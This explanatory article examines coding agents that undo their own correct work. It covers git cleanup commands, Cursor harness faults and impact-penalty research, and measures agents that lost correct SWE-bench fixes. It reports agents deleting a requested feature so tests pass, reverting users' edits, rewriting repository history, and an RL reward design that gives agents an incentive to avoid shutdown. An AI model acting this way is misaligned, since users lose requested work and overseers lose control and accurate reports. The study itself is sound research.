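# AI agents that undo their own finished work while cleaning up

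## What does it mean for an agent to undo its own result?

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs software over many steps, using tools such as a shell for commands and an editor for files. Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. Each combines a model with a harness, which is the software that runs the model's commands, stores its history and sets its permissions. A user describes a task in ordinary language, the agent works on the files in a folder, and the user receives the folder as the agent left it.

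Sometimes an agent achieves the right result and then undoes it. For example, it fixes a bug and later restores the old file, or it produces a document and deletes it along with its temporary files. The user loses an intended effect, which is a change that the user asked for or that was the reason for the task. Changes that the task did not need are side effects, and removing those is usually welcome. AI safety researchers call the cancelling of an agent's own earlier effects "offsetting", and they compare effects with a baseline, such as the state of the world before the agent began. No known study measures how often coding agents cancel an intended effect, so any assessment of the problem must draw on research into related questions.

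### An example: the invoice task

Suppose a user keeps a small billing program in a git repository. Git is a version-control program that stores the history of a folder, called a repository, as a series of snapshots called commits. The user asks an agent to fix a rounding error in `invoice.py` and to create a file, `report.csv`, with the corrected totals. The old code rounds the tax on each line of an invoice to the cent before adding up the results, so three lines with a tax of 0.334 each give 0.99 instead of 1.00.

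The agent writes a short script, `repro.py`, that reproduces the error. It adds a print statement to `invoice.py` to see the values, moves the rounding to the end of the sum, runs the script again and gets 1.00. Then it generates `report.csv`. Both deliverables (the things the user expects to have at the end) now exist, and so do two leftovers, the print statement and the scratch file `repro.py`. The change to `invoice.py` looks like this, with a minus before the old line and a plus before the new ones:

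```
-    return sum(round(line.tax, 2) for line in lines)
+    print("DEBUG", [line.tax for line in lines])
+    return round(sum(line.tax for line in lines), 2)
```

An agent that wants to know what it has changed will usually run `git status`. The short form of the command, `git status -s`, prints this:

```
 M invoice.py
?? report.csv
?? repro.py
```

`M` marks a modified tracked file, and `??` marks an untracked file. What each later command destroys depends on this distinction. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* defines tracked files as those in the last commit plus any newly staged files. All other files in the folder are untracked. Running `git add` stages a file, which marks its current version for the next commit, and `git commit` then stores that version in the history. `invoice.py` is tracked and modified, but its new version is neither staged nor committed. The two new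 files are untracked, so git has no copy of them.

Neither mark separates what the user wanted from leftovers of the agent's work. The line for `invoice.py` covers both a wanted and an unwanted change, and the list of untracked files includes both a deliverable and a scrap file. `git diff` would show the exact lines changed in `invoice.py`, but not which of them the user needs. That information is in the user's request.

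When `git status` has nothing left to list, it prints that the working tree (the files currently on disk) is "clean". The agent can get there from the state above either by deleting the leftovers and committing the fix and the report, or by throwing away all four changes. Git prints "nothing to commit, working tree clean" in both cases.

### What the cleanup commands destroy

Here is what several plausible ways of tidying up would do to the invoice task.

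| Action | Fix in `invoice.py` | Debug print | `repro.py` | `report.csv` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `repro.py` and the print line | kept | removed | removed | kept |
| `git checkout -- .` | lost | removed | kept | kept |
| `git clean -fd` | kept | kept | removed | lost |
| `git stash`, with no `git stash pop` | set aside | set aside | kept | kept |
| `git reset --hard`, then `git clean -fd` | lost | removed | removed | lost |

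Only the action in the top row is cleanup. It takes two small edits, and the agent has to keep track of which line and which file it added for its own convenience.

`git checkout -- .` restores every tracked file under the current folder, as does the newer `git restore .`. Either command quickly removes a debug print, but it also removes the fix, because both are uncommitted changes to the same file. The report survives, so the user finds a table of correct totals beside a program that still computes wrong ones. According to Git's manual page, `git checkout` with a path takes the file from the index, also called the staging area. If the agent had staged the corrected `invoice.py` before adding the print, the same command would have removed the print and kept the fix.

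`git clean -fd` deletes untracked files and folders. Git's *Stashing and Cleaning* advises care because there is often no way to retrieve their content. With `-n` in place of `-f`, the command only prints what it would remove, here `report.csv` and `repro.py`. This dry run does little good unless the agent then checks each name against the request instead of assuming that every untracked file is rubbish.

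Many projects also keep a `.gitignore` file, a list of patterns for generated files that git should leave out of its listings. If that list contained `*.csv`, the report would not show up in `git status`, and `git clean -fd` would not delete it. With `-x` added, the command would delete the report too. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's February 2026 system card for a coding model, lists `git clean -xfd` as a dangerous operation that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can hide. A user who ends the invoice task with those words probably wants only `repro.py` deleted.

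`git stash` is the least destructive of these commands and perhaps the easiest to misuse. It saves changes to tracked files on a stack and restores the last committed versions in the folder. `git stash pop` brings the changes back. An agent has a good reason to stash its fix in the middle of a task, because it can then run `repro.py` against the old code and confirm that the error was there before. If the session ends before the agent runs `git stash pop`, the fix is still in the stash but missing from the user's program. If the agent also regenerates `report.csv` while the fix is stashed, the report will have the wrong totals. By default, `git stash` leaves untracked files in place, but with `-u` it would also move the report and the script out of the folder and into the stash.

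### Which losses a user can reverse

How much lost work the user can recover depends mostly on whether git stored it. According to Git's *Undoing Things*, users can almost always recover what they have committed, but anything they lose that was never committed "is likely never to be seen again".

Committed work is hard to destroy because removing a commit from a branch does not erase it. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* demonstrates this on a repository with five commits. A hard reset to the third commit removes the last two from the branch's history. The reflog, a local record of every commit the repository has had checked out, still lists them, and creating a branch at the right entry restores both. Even if the reflog is deleted, `git fsck --full` searches git's store directly and prints "dangling" commits, which nothing else points to. Garbage collection removes such objects only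 once they are a few months old. The same search can find a dropped stash, because git stores a stash as a commit.

The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Using Git with coding agents* that everything in git can always be undone, and that an agent can probably find lost code if someone had committed or stashed it. But in the invoice task the agent committed nothing, so git has no copy of the fix after `git checkout -- .` and no copy of the report after `git clean -fd`.

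Copies of the work may survive outside git. Some harnesses save checkpoints, which are file states the user can return to, and the trajectory, the full record of what the agent did and saw, normally contains the text of every edit. *How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes a Claude Code session that rewrote a repository's history and left only 7 of about 32 expected commits. The agent had first made a backup branch, but the rewriting tool processed every branch, including the backup. The developer rebuilt the code from Claude Code's logs. A commit therefore protects work well against an ordinary revert, but less well against an agent that edits the history itself.

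An agent may also be able to remake a file like `report.csv` quickly if the fix is still in place, but not a file that took a night to compute.

All of this helps only if someone notices that something is missing. The old rounding error will still appear when a user runs the program, or when a test suite checks the folder after the agent stops, whether the fix is permanently lost or can be restored from a stash with one command.

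### Three forms of undoing

In the invoice task, an agent can revert a completed fix, as `git checkout -- .` does to `invoice.py`, or delete an artifact that the user wanted, as `git clean -fd` does to `report.csv`. Restoring a file after a failed attempt is ordinary debugging, so reverting is a problem only if the attempt had worked and nothing equally good replaces it.

An agent can also remove a feature to make the tests pass or the tree look tidy. Suppose the user had also asked for invoices in a second currency. The agent adds the option, and an older test that expects every total in euros starts to fail. The agent could repair the option, update the test if the request has made it out of date, or ask the user. It could also delete the new option, which would make every test pass but leave the user without the feature they asked for. The agent can do this line by line in its editor,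 without any git command, so the deletion looks like any other edit. This form is therefore harder to detect than the other two, where a reviewer can at least search the trajectory for a handful of commands.

### Losses that look the same from outside

Two other events leave a user with the same complaint, that work was there and now is not.

A related failure is overwriting the user's edits. People often keep editing files in a folder while an agent works in it, so the agent finds changes it did not make. OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions in this situation. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it added a simulated user to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good outcomes. The simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward if it did not revert them. This is good evidence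 that coding models revert work they should leave alone, and that a developer considered the problem serious enough to train against. It is only indirect evidence that agents undo their own results, because the reward covers the user's changes and would not be affected if the model discarded its own fix. One command can do both kinds of damage. If the user had corrected a typo in `invoice.py` during the task, `git checkout -- .` would remove that correction along with the agent's fix.

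The other is a fault in the harness, which can reset files without any decision by the model. Razumovskiy (2026) reported such a case on Cursor's user forum in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*. On 28 March 2026, about two and a half hours into a session, the agent had finished refactoring more than 25 files, and all the test suites passed. The user then asked about an unrelated bug. Twenty-eight seconds into the step in which the agent was reading and searching files, a plain `git stash` removed the changes to 45 files (641 lines added, 183 deleted) from the working tree. The agent carried on with the old versions. Because the harness had also summarised the conversation to save space, the agent's context no longer held a full account of what it had changed.

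Razumovskiy first suspected the summarising. He tested this by modifying 13 files and filling the context until a summary occurred, but no stash appeared. He also suspected Cursor's checkpoints, but a Cursor staff member replied that these are separate from git and that the event appeared to be a bug in which an "internal workspace operation" ran destructive git commands without asking. The staff member called it a known class of issue but named no trigger in the exchange that followed. By then someone had dropped the stash, though `git fsck` still listed it as a dangling commit.

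The evidence for a harness fault is strong but not conclusive. Razumovskiy had Cursor's own agent collect it, so the claim that no terminal command ran during that step depends on the agent's reading of its logs, though the timestamps and the dangling commit do not.

The cause is less clear in the report *Cursor keeps re-writing many files in my project*. A long agent chat had left many files at zero bytes, and the user restored them from the editor's local history. Cursor's main process then rewrote the same hundred or so files with identical content about every five minutes. Sometimes a configuration file was briefly empty in the middle of a write, which crashed the user's development server. A tool that logs which process writes to which file identified Cursor as the source of the rewriting. The user guessed, with Cursor's help, that saved checkpoint state was being replayed on a timer,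 but this explanation does not settle whether the model or the harness originally emptied the files.

These cases make it hard to treat user complaints as evidence about models. A user could reasonably write "The agent reverted my changes" after a model ran `git checkout -- .`, after a harness ran `git stash` by itself, or after the user's own script reset the folder on a schedule. Git's reflog shows when the repository moved to a certain commit, but not whether a model chose the command. `git checkout -- .` and `git clean` leave no entry in the reflog because they do not change which commit is checked out. To attribute a loss to the model, one needs the trajectory containing the command or edit.

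## Why would an agent be rewarded for undoing its work, and when is undoing right?

If a trajectory shows that the model chose to run the command that destroyed the agent's work, the model may simply have made a mistake. Research on reinforcement learning describes another possibility, that the agent earns more reward by completing the task and then undoing the result than by leaving the result in place. This research uses small simulated agents, and whether language models have any such incentive is a separate question. But it shows how a reasonable-looking reward can produce the behaviour, and it has led to several attempts to define when an agent should undo its work.

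### A reward with a penalty for impact

To train an agent by reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. The agent then learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. If the designer rewards a robot only for crossing a room quickly, the robot has no reason to walk around a vase in its way. The designer could subtract reward for breaking the vase, but would then have to do the same for everything else in the room.

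*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its surroundings, whatever the task is. Designers can usually write the task part. The other part would have to cover everything that ought to stay as it is, so designers use a rough approximation, an impact penalty that takes away more reward the more the agent changes. This assumes that people have already arranged the world more or less as they want it.

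The penalised reward has this form:

```
R(state) = R_spec(state) − λ · d(state, baseline)
```

- `R_spec` is the reward that the designer specified, mostly for doing the task.
- The baseline can be, for instance, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.
- `d` is the deviation measure, a number for how far the actual state is from the baseline.
- `λ` is a scale of zero or more that sets how much the penalty counts against the specified reward. If it is too small, the agent causes side effects. If it is too large, the agent does little or nothing.

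This formula does not distinguish intended effects from side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) rely on `λ` to make the distinction. They compare a robot that breaks a vase by taking a short cut with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible and incur a penalty. But the short cut saves only a little time, whereas the robot cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a suitable `λ`, the penalty exceeds the small gain from the short cut but stays below the large reward for the omelette.

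The penalty also applies to intended effects, so the task reward has to make up for it. This works as long as the agent receives the reward and the penalty together, but it can fail if the reward comes once and the penalty continues.

### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, which works well if nothing else in the world changes. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a world that changes by itself. They used a gridworld, a small board on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it, while the agent only has to reach a goal square. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the world differs from the starting state, and the agent is penalized for the difference. With two of the three deviation measures they tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt. The researchers call this interference.

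The inaction baseline avoids this problem. It is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized when the sushi is eaten. In the sushi experiment, every penalty with this baseline led to close to the best possible performance.

The inaction baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing, which may be far from what anyone wants. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes. The baseline only separates the agent's effects from everything else, so an agent that saves something from destruction moves the world away from the baseline.

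### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a second gridworld to test this. A vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt. It should do so and then stay put.

If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken. An intact vase therefore differs from the inaction baseline, and the agent is penalized for that difference at every step after the rescue. It keeps the reward it has already collected whatever happens next, so its best policy is to put the vase back on the belt and let it break. *Worrying about the Vase*, an early blog post on impact penalties, quotes the passage where Krakovna first described this behaviour and called it "overcompensation". The post attributes the behaviour to distance measures that count saving a vase as being as large a change as breaking one.

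Suppose, for example, that the agent gets a one-time reward of 1 for taking the vase off the belt, that `λ` is 0.2, and that eight steps remain. The distance is 1 for every step on which the vase is off the belt and 0 for every other step.

- Keeping the vase off the belt: 1 − 0.2 × 8 = −0.6
- Returning it after one step: 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8
- Doing nothing: 0

An agent that does what the designer wanted ends up with less reward than one that never touched the vase. Reducing `λ` does not make keeping the vase off better than returning it. With `λ` at 0.01, keeping it off earns 0.92 and returning it earns 0.99. Returning it earns more for any `λ` above zero, because after the first step the agent can influence only the penalty. If `λ` is above 1, the penalty for even one step exceeds the reward, so the agent leaves the vase alone.

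### Which penalties produced the behaviour

In the experiment, an episode lasted 20 steps and the reward for the rescue was 50. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, a simple method that keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state. It trained for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without random exploration. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of the scale β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best results, judged by a hidden score for what the designer really wanted. A score of 1 meant that the agent behaved as intended, and 0 meant that the vase broke. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

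In this small world, an agent with no safety penalty scored 0.98. Adding any of several penalties with the inaction baseline caused the agent to fail, scoring 0 even at the best of the eight scales.

Whether it did so depended on the deviation measure. Two of the three measures rest on reachability, which is a number for how easily an agent in state `x` could get to state `y`:

```
reach(x, y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves,
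              where N is the number of steps from x to y
```

If `γ` is 0.99, each extra step makes a state count as slightly less reachable. This is the discounted version. If `γ` is 1, the number of steps makes no difference, and all that counts is whether the agent can get there. With `s` for the actual state and `b` for the baseline, the measures are:

```
Unreachability:         d = 1 − reach(s, b)
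Relative reachability:  d = average over all states x of max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)
Attainable utility:     d = average over reward functions r of |V_r(b) − V_r(s)|
```

Here `V_r(s)` is the most reward of type `r` that an agent could still collect from state `s`. Relative reachability, as written, counts only options the agent has lost. Attainable utility, from work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, counts any change, including a gain. The researchers also swapped these features, so each measure has one version that counts only losses and another that counts all changes.

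They used the same measures in another gridworld, where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. The table gives the results for the inaction baseline in both gridworlds.

| Deviation measure | Does the vase stay off the belt? | Does the agent leave the off switch alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | no | yes |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | yes | yes |
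| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | no | no |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all changes | no | yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | yes | no |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | sometimes | no |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all changes | no | yes |

The discounted measures fail because they penalize the agent for making the broken vase slightly harder to reach. If the agent would need five steps to put the vase back and let it break, the discounted unreachability of that outcome is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. The agent incurs this small penalty at every step. The undiscounted measures that count only losses give the agent no penalty to offset after the rescue, because it could still break the vase at any time and so has lost no option.

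Measures that count all changes fail for a different reason. Saving the vase lets the agent do things it could not do with a broken one, and these measures penalise that gain, even though it is what made the rescue worthwhile. But this symmetric treatment of gains and losses, which *Worrying about the Vase* points to, cannot be the whole explanation, because discounted relative reachability produced the behaviour even when it counted only losses.

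No version of relative reachability or attainable utility passed both tests with the inaction baseline. Undiscounted unreachability passed both, but it gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible act, large or small. As a result, in a further experiment the agent pushed a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it, although a slightly longer route would have left the box movable.

Undiscounted relative reachability that penalizes only losses was among the best-performing combinations across the vase, sushi and box experiments. But it doesn't penalize a mess that someone could later reverse, however tedious the work. A designer who also wants the agent to avoid reversible damage needs a different baseline.

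These gridworlds have only a few squares, and the researchers gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. They describe the experiments as a proof of concept. The results show that this kind of reward can make undoing the task the best policy and that a learning agent will find that policy. They don't indicate how often a more complex agent would undo its task.

### Comparing one action at a time

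Krakovna and colleagues recommended the stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues had introduced. It compares the actual state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing only at the latest step, so the baseline includes the effects of everything the agent did before that step.

In the illustration, the baseline at each step is to do nothing. Taking the vase off the belt departs from that baseline, so the agent receives a penalty of 0.2. If the agent then does nothing, the vase stays where it is and there is no further penalty. Putting the vase back departs from the baseline again and adds another 0.2.

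- Keeping the vase off the belt: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- Returning it: 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6

The agent now earns more by leaving its result alone. In the vase experiment, all the penalties with this baseline performed well.

The stepwise baseline on its own misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time the vase hits the ground, the baseline already includes the fall, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. At each step, a model of the environment predicts what would follow from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing from then on. The penalty depends on the difference between the two predictions. The vase breaks only in the prediction from the actual state, so the agent is penalized when it drops the vase.

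A baseline that restarts at every step can also leave too many side effects unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at almost any moment would cause a crash. Spilling coffee in the car has no impact compared with a crash, so the agent would get no penalty for it.

### The open door

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, recommended against the stepwise baseline. Their main example is an agent that has to go to a shop. It must open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Closing the door cancels an effect of the agent's own earlier action, so it is offsetting, just like putting the vase back on the belt, but here offsetting is the right thing to do.

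With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the penalties fall as follows.

1. The agent opens the door. The rollout predicts that, if the agent does nothing more, the wind will break the vase. The agent pays for the broken vase now.
2. The agent stands outside, and the baseline restarts from there. The door is open in this new default, so the vase breaks in the default future too.
3. If the agent walks away, the vase breaks as the baseline predicts. There is no difference and no further penalty.
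4. If the agent closes the door, it does not get back what it paid in step 1.

With the earlier numbers, a reward of 1 for reaching the shop and a distance of 1 for the predicted breakage, the agent earns 0.8 whether or not it closes the door. If the deviation measure counts all changes, the agent earns slightly less by closing the door, because saving the vase now departs from the default. Krakovna said in a May 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that the stepwise baseline would penalise closing the door.

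The inaction baseline gives the right incentive here. If the agent had stayed at home, the door would have stayed shut and the vase would be intact. A broken vase differs from that state for as long as the agent is running, and closing the door keeps the vase from breaking.

The door example is an argument about a six-state model. Krakovna and colleagues did not train an agent on it, but the conclusion follows from the definition of the stepwise baseline and does not depend on how an agent learns. The baseline stops an agent from undoing its result only because it removes the reward for undoing anything.

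### Instrumental effects and consequences of the task

Putting the vase back and closing the door are the same kind of action, so a penalty can distinguish between them only if it uses more information than the distance from a baseline.

Lindner and colleagues distinguish effects that are instrumental to the task from consequences of completing it. The open door is instrumental because it helps the agent get to the shop, much as a scratch file helps a coding agent find a bug. Nobody wants the door open for its own sake, so undoing this kind of effect is desirable offsetting. The intact vase is a consequence of completing the task and the reason somebody set the task, so undoing that effect is undesirable offsetting.

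Their account also explains why the problem arises so easily. A designer usually rewards the event that signals completion, such as the vase leaving the belt. The task has many consequences after that, and the designer cannot reward them all unless the task is simple. Consequences without a reward count as zero in `R_spec`, but they still differ from the baseline, so the penalty applies to them in full.

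Krakovna and colleagues word the distinction slightly differently in their 2020 paper, asking whether the effect is part of the task's objective. The two versions agree about the door and the vase, but they differ on an example that Krakovna discussed with AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, in which an agent builds a nuclear power plant that causes pollution. The pollution is a consequence of completing the task, so the wording of Lindner and colleagues seems to imply that the agent shouldn't undo it. But the pollution isn't part of the objective, and Krakovna and Filan both took it for granted that the agent should clean it up.

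The 2020 wording therefore gives the better answer, but it is harder to apply because the agent has to judge whether an effect belongs to the objective. That depends on what the person who set the task wanted, whereas causation is a fact about the world that an agent with a good enough model could work out.

The age of a change also matters. In *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel argue that short-term offsetting is often useful, as with the door, but that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. People can thus come to rely on an instrumental effect, even though the task never required it to last.

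### Letting the task reward protect the result

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues also suggests returning to the inaction baseline, which allows all offsetting, and changing the task reward so that the agent no longer benefits from undoing the result. Instead of a single reward for taking the vase off the belt, the agent receives a reward in every state where the vase is safe.

Suppose the agent earns 0.25 for each of the eight steps on which the vase is safely off the belt, and the penalty is still 0.2 per step.

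- Keeping the vase off the belt: 8 × 0.25 − 8 × 0.2 = 0.4
- Returning it after one step: 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05

Keeping it off is now the better policy. In the door example, the agent still has a reason to close the door, because the inaction baseline still contains an intact vase and the task reward does not depend on the door being open.

The proposal divides the work sensibly, because a designer can fairly be expected to say what the completed task looks like, while listing everything an agent should leave alone is impossible. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna called the original vase reward badly designed. An early version of the gridworld let the agent collect the reward repeatedly by moving the vase off the belt and back on. She prevented this by arranging the squares so that a returned vase was always ahead of the agent, which could never catch up with it.

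However, the per-step reward has to be larger than the per-step penalty. With a reward of 0.15 per step, keeping the vase safe for eight steps earns −0.4, so the agent does best by never touching it. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to the proposal, one of which starts from this need for a large enough reward.

An agent can complete its task and still cause side effects. If the reward for being in a completed state is high enough to prevent offsetting, it may also be high enough to make the agent accept those side effects. With a reward of 0.25 per step, an agent that could keep the vase safe only by causing some other change would tolerate an extra distance of up to 0.25. If a cautious designer raised the reward to 1 per step, the agent would tolerate an extra distance of up to 4, four times the impact of the rescue itself.

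One reply is to fix the reward first and then raise `λ` as far as the task allows, as Krakovna and colleagues did in their 2020 experiments. This leaves little room for unnecessary damage. But the designer needs a safe place to try different values of `λ`, and Lindner and colleagues warn that the usable range may be very narrow. A designer who starts with a high `λ` and lowers it in steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

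Another objection is that many tasks have no completed state. Elsewhere in their paper, Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to the rate of production. The plant never finishes producing, so the designer has no completed state to reward.

The proposal also gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, because the agent keeps earning reward after the task is done. In the illustration, each further step with the vase safe is worth 0.05 after the penalty, and an agent switched off after three steps loses 0.25. With the single reward, it has nothing more to gain from staying on. Fixing the offsetting problem this way may create an incentive that safety researchers consider more dangerous than offsetting.

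Of the three objections, the one about side effects is a matter of degree, and careful tuning could reduce the problem. The other two concern the form of the reward and would remain whatever numbers the designer chose. In the interview, Filan added that people will want capable AI systems to produce things like a cure for cancer, whose value lies in what others later do with them. A reward function would have to cover all those later benefits to protect them. Krakovna replied that she was not sure this was feasible.

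### Later attempts at a better baseline

In the interview, Krakovna also mentioned a hybrid baseline that runs from the beginning until the agent completes the task, then restarts from that state. In the vase illustration with the original single reward, keeping the vase off the belt would earn 0.8. Returning it would earn −0.6, since the vase would be missing from its new default position for seven steps. The agent would still have a reason to close the door on its way to the shop.

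She called the idea "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer to what the right baseline was. One weakness is that damage already set in motion but yet to occur when the baseline restarts becomes part of the new default, unless the penalty calculated at that moment also covers future effects. A task that gives a reward at every step has no single point of completion at which to restart the baseline, and restarting it with each reward would turn it back into the stepwise baseline.

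Lindner and colleagues propose to identify the consequences of a task with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. If the task has a goal state, the consequences of completing the task are whatever that state directly causes. Under a new baseline, the agent could not interfere with these consequences but could offset everything else. It would then keep the vase off the belt and could still close the door. But someone has to supply the graph, and tasks without a goal state remain an open problem, as the paper acknowledges. The pollution from the power plant would also count as a consequence, so the agent would have to leave it in place.

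Naiff and Goel consider a compromise based on time. The agent plans a certain number of steps ahead, and the penalty compares the result with doing nothing over the same window. This gives the agent a reason to undo temporary effects soon after it causes them, but no reason to undo old ones. They suggest that even undesirable offsetting may not be too bad if it is confined to a short window. But in the vase example, with a window of three steps, keeping the vase off the belt earns 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4, while returning it after one step earns 0.8. The agent still has a reason to return the vase, which can break even if the result is at risk only briefly.

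*All's Well That Ends Well*, a 2022 paper by Charlie Griffin and colleagues, changes how the penalty adds up over time. At each step the agent is penalised only for the change in its distance from the baseline, so it gets a reward for moving back towards the baseline. The paper proves that these amounts cancel over a whole episode, leaving a total that depends only on the agent's final impact. This suits the door example, because an agent that closes the door in time receives no net penalty for having opened it. It does not protect the vase if the baseline is still the world in which the agent did nothing. Without discounting, the agent in the illustration scores 0.8 for keeping the vase off the belt and 1 for returning it, so returning it is still the better policy, although the gap has shrunk from 1.4 to 0.2.

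More recent work mostly changes other parts of the formula. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline, because it penalises each action only once and doesn't penalise doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner's attainable utility method. It allows other ways of scoring an action's impact and adjusts `λ` while the agent runs, which yields formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Neither paper gives the agent a way to tell the vase case from the door case.

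## How often do coding agents lose a correct fix they have already made?

In the most direct measurement so far, 1–8% of the runs in which a coding agent reached a correct fix ended with a broken one. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measured this by testing the code after every step of each run. Comparable figures are rare because benchmarks usually score only the code that an agent submits. SWE-bench, for example, gives the agent a real bug report from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on the final code. An agent that fixes the bug and then loses the fix therefore scores zero, just like an agent that never finds the bug.

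*TRAJEVAL* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, put 39.7% of the failures it classified under "Coherence Collapse", in which the agent reaches the right code and then abandons or breaks its progress. But most of these runs probably never contained a correct fix. The researchers confirmed five runs in which the agent lost one.

### Comparing a run with the developers' patch

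Every SWE-bench task comes with a reference patch, the set of changes with which the project's own developers fixed the bug. Kim and colleagues used it as a guide to where the agent had to go. They listed the files the agent opened, the functions it saw and the functions it changed, and compared each list with the reference patch. Their main measure is recall, the share of the necessary items that the agent reached. For edits it is:

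```
edit recall = functions that both the agent and the developers changed
              / functions that the developers changed
```

If the developers changed two functions and the agent changed one of them along with three others, its edit recall is 0.5.

This treats the developers' fix as the standard, although a bug can have several good fixes. The researchers checked the assumption on 350 tasks that at least two models had solved. In 93.7% of them, all the successful models changed exactly the same functions, so the location of a fix varies little even if its code does.

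The data are 16,758 trajectories from seven models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models. The models ran in three harnesses, SWE-Agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent, which works only through shell commands. Of these trajectories, 9,500 are attempts at the 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a subset whose patches people have checked. The other 7,258 are attempts at 382 tasks from PolyBench Verified, which also covers Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

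Kim and colleagues assigned each failed run to the earliest stage at which recall fell below one half. An agent that opened fewer than half of the right files failed at searching, and one that opened enough files but looked at fewer than half of the right functions failed at reading. With SWE-Agent on SWE-bench, 914 of 1,607 failed runs passed every stage, meaning the agent had changed at least half of the right functions.

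### What went wrong in the 914 failures

A fixed rule sorted the 914 runs by three signals: how many of the developers' line deletions the agent also made, how many of the tokens (words and symbols) the developers added also appear in the agent's additions, and how many times the agent edited the right file.

| Kind of failure | Share of the 914 | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Confused thrashing | 29.1% | Three or more edits to the right file, with little overlap |
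| Near-correct, then corrupted | 10.6% (97 runs) | More than half of the deletions and of the added tokens match |
| Right place, wrong logic | 33.0% | Partial overlap, or a different use of functions |
| Wrong function in the right file | 17.6% | Little overlap, few edits |
| Incomplete fix | 7.9% | Some of the deletions match |
| No edit to the right file | 1.8% | No edit by the editor's replace command |

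The top two rows make up Coherence Collapse. The rule removes runs with a strong overlap before it checks for thrashing, so most thrashing agents never came close to the developers' fix. Kim and colleagues describe such a run, in which GPT-5 had to correct how the web framework Django interprets two-digit years in dates and never produced a working fix. It tried to edit the right file four times. Two attempts failed because the text it wanted to replace was no longer there, and the final patch changed an unrelated file.

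Calling the remaining 97 runs, in the second row, "corrupted" is still partly an interpretation. The rule compares tokens across all of an agent's edits but doesn't check what happened to those tokens in the final patch. It would therefore put a run in the same row if the agent wrote a nearly correct edit, kept it to the end and failed because of the remaining error. Such an edit could share most of its tokens with a correct patch and differ only in a single comparison sign.

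The researchers therefore took the edit from each of the 97 runs that overlapped most with the developers' patch and compared the two piece by piece, ignoring spacing, comments and import lines. Five edits matched exactly, 25 nearly matched, 66 matched in part, and one was different.

The researchers then rebuilt the code for each of the five exact matches as it stood in the middle of the run and ran the official SWE-bench tests on it. All five passed the tests for the bug and the tests for everything that had worked before. This was expected, since the edits were the same as the developers' own, but it confirms that in five runs the agent had a complete fix but submitted something worse. The researchers also tried to test the 25 near matches, but their method for rebuilding the patches introduced errors, so nobody knows how many of those worked.

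Five runs are about 0.5% of the 914 failures. If all 25 near matches had also worked, the share would be 3.3%. The true number of losses could be higher, because a correct fix worded differently from the developers' would not count as an exact match. The study also starts from failures, so it cannot show what share of correct fixes agents later lost.

The broader category is fairly stable. A second author labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the rule's labels and agreed with them on the main classes in 90% of cases. In all ten disagreements, the author's label was Coherence Collapse and the rule's was not. With slightly different thresholds, the share of Coherence Collapse ranged from 36% to 56%, and on PolyBench it was 32.3% of 455 failures. All of these checks used SWE-Agent, so the taxonomy has not been tested on a second harness.

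### A correct fix destroyed by a second attempt

One of the confirmed losses involves Qwen3-32B and another Django bug. Django's class for text fields, `CharField`, always added a check on the maximum length, even when the field had no maximum. The developers fixed this by applying the check only if a maximum is set.

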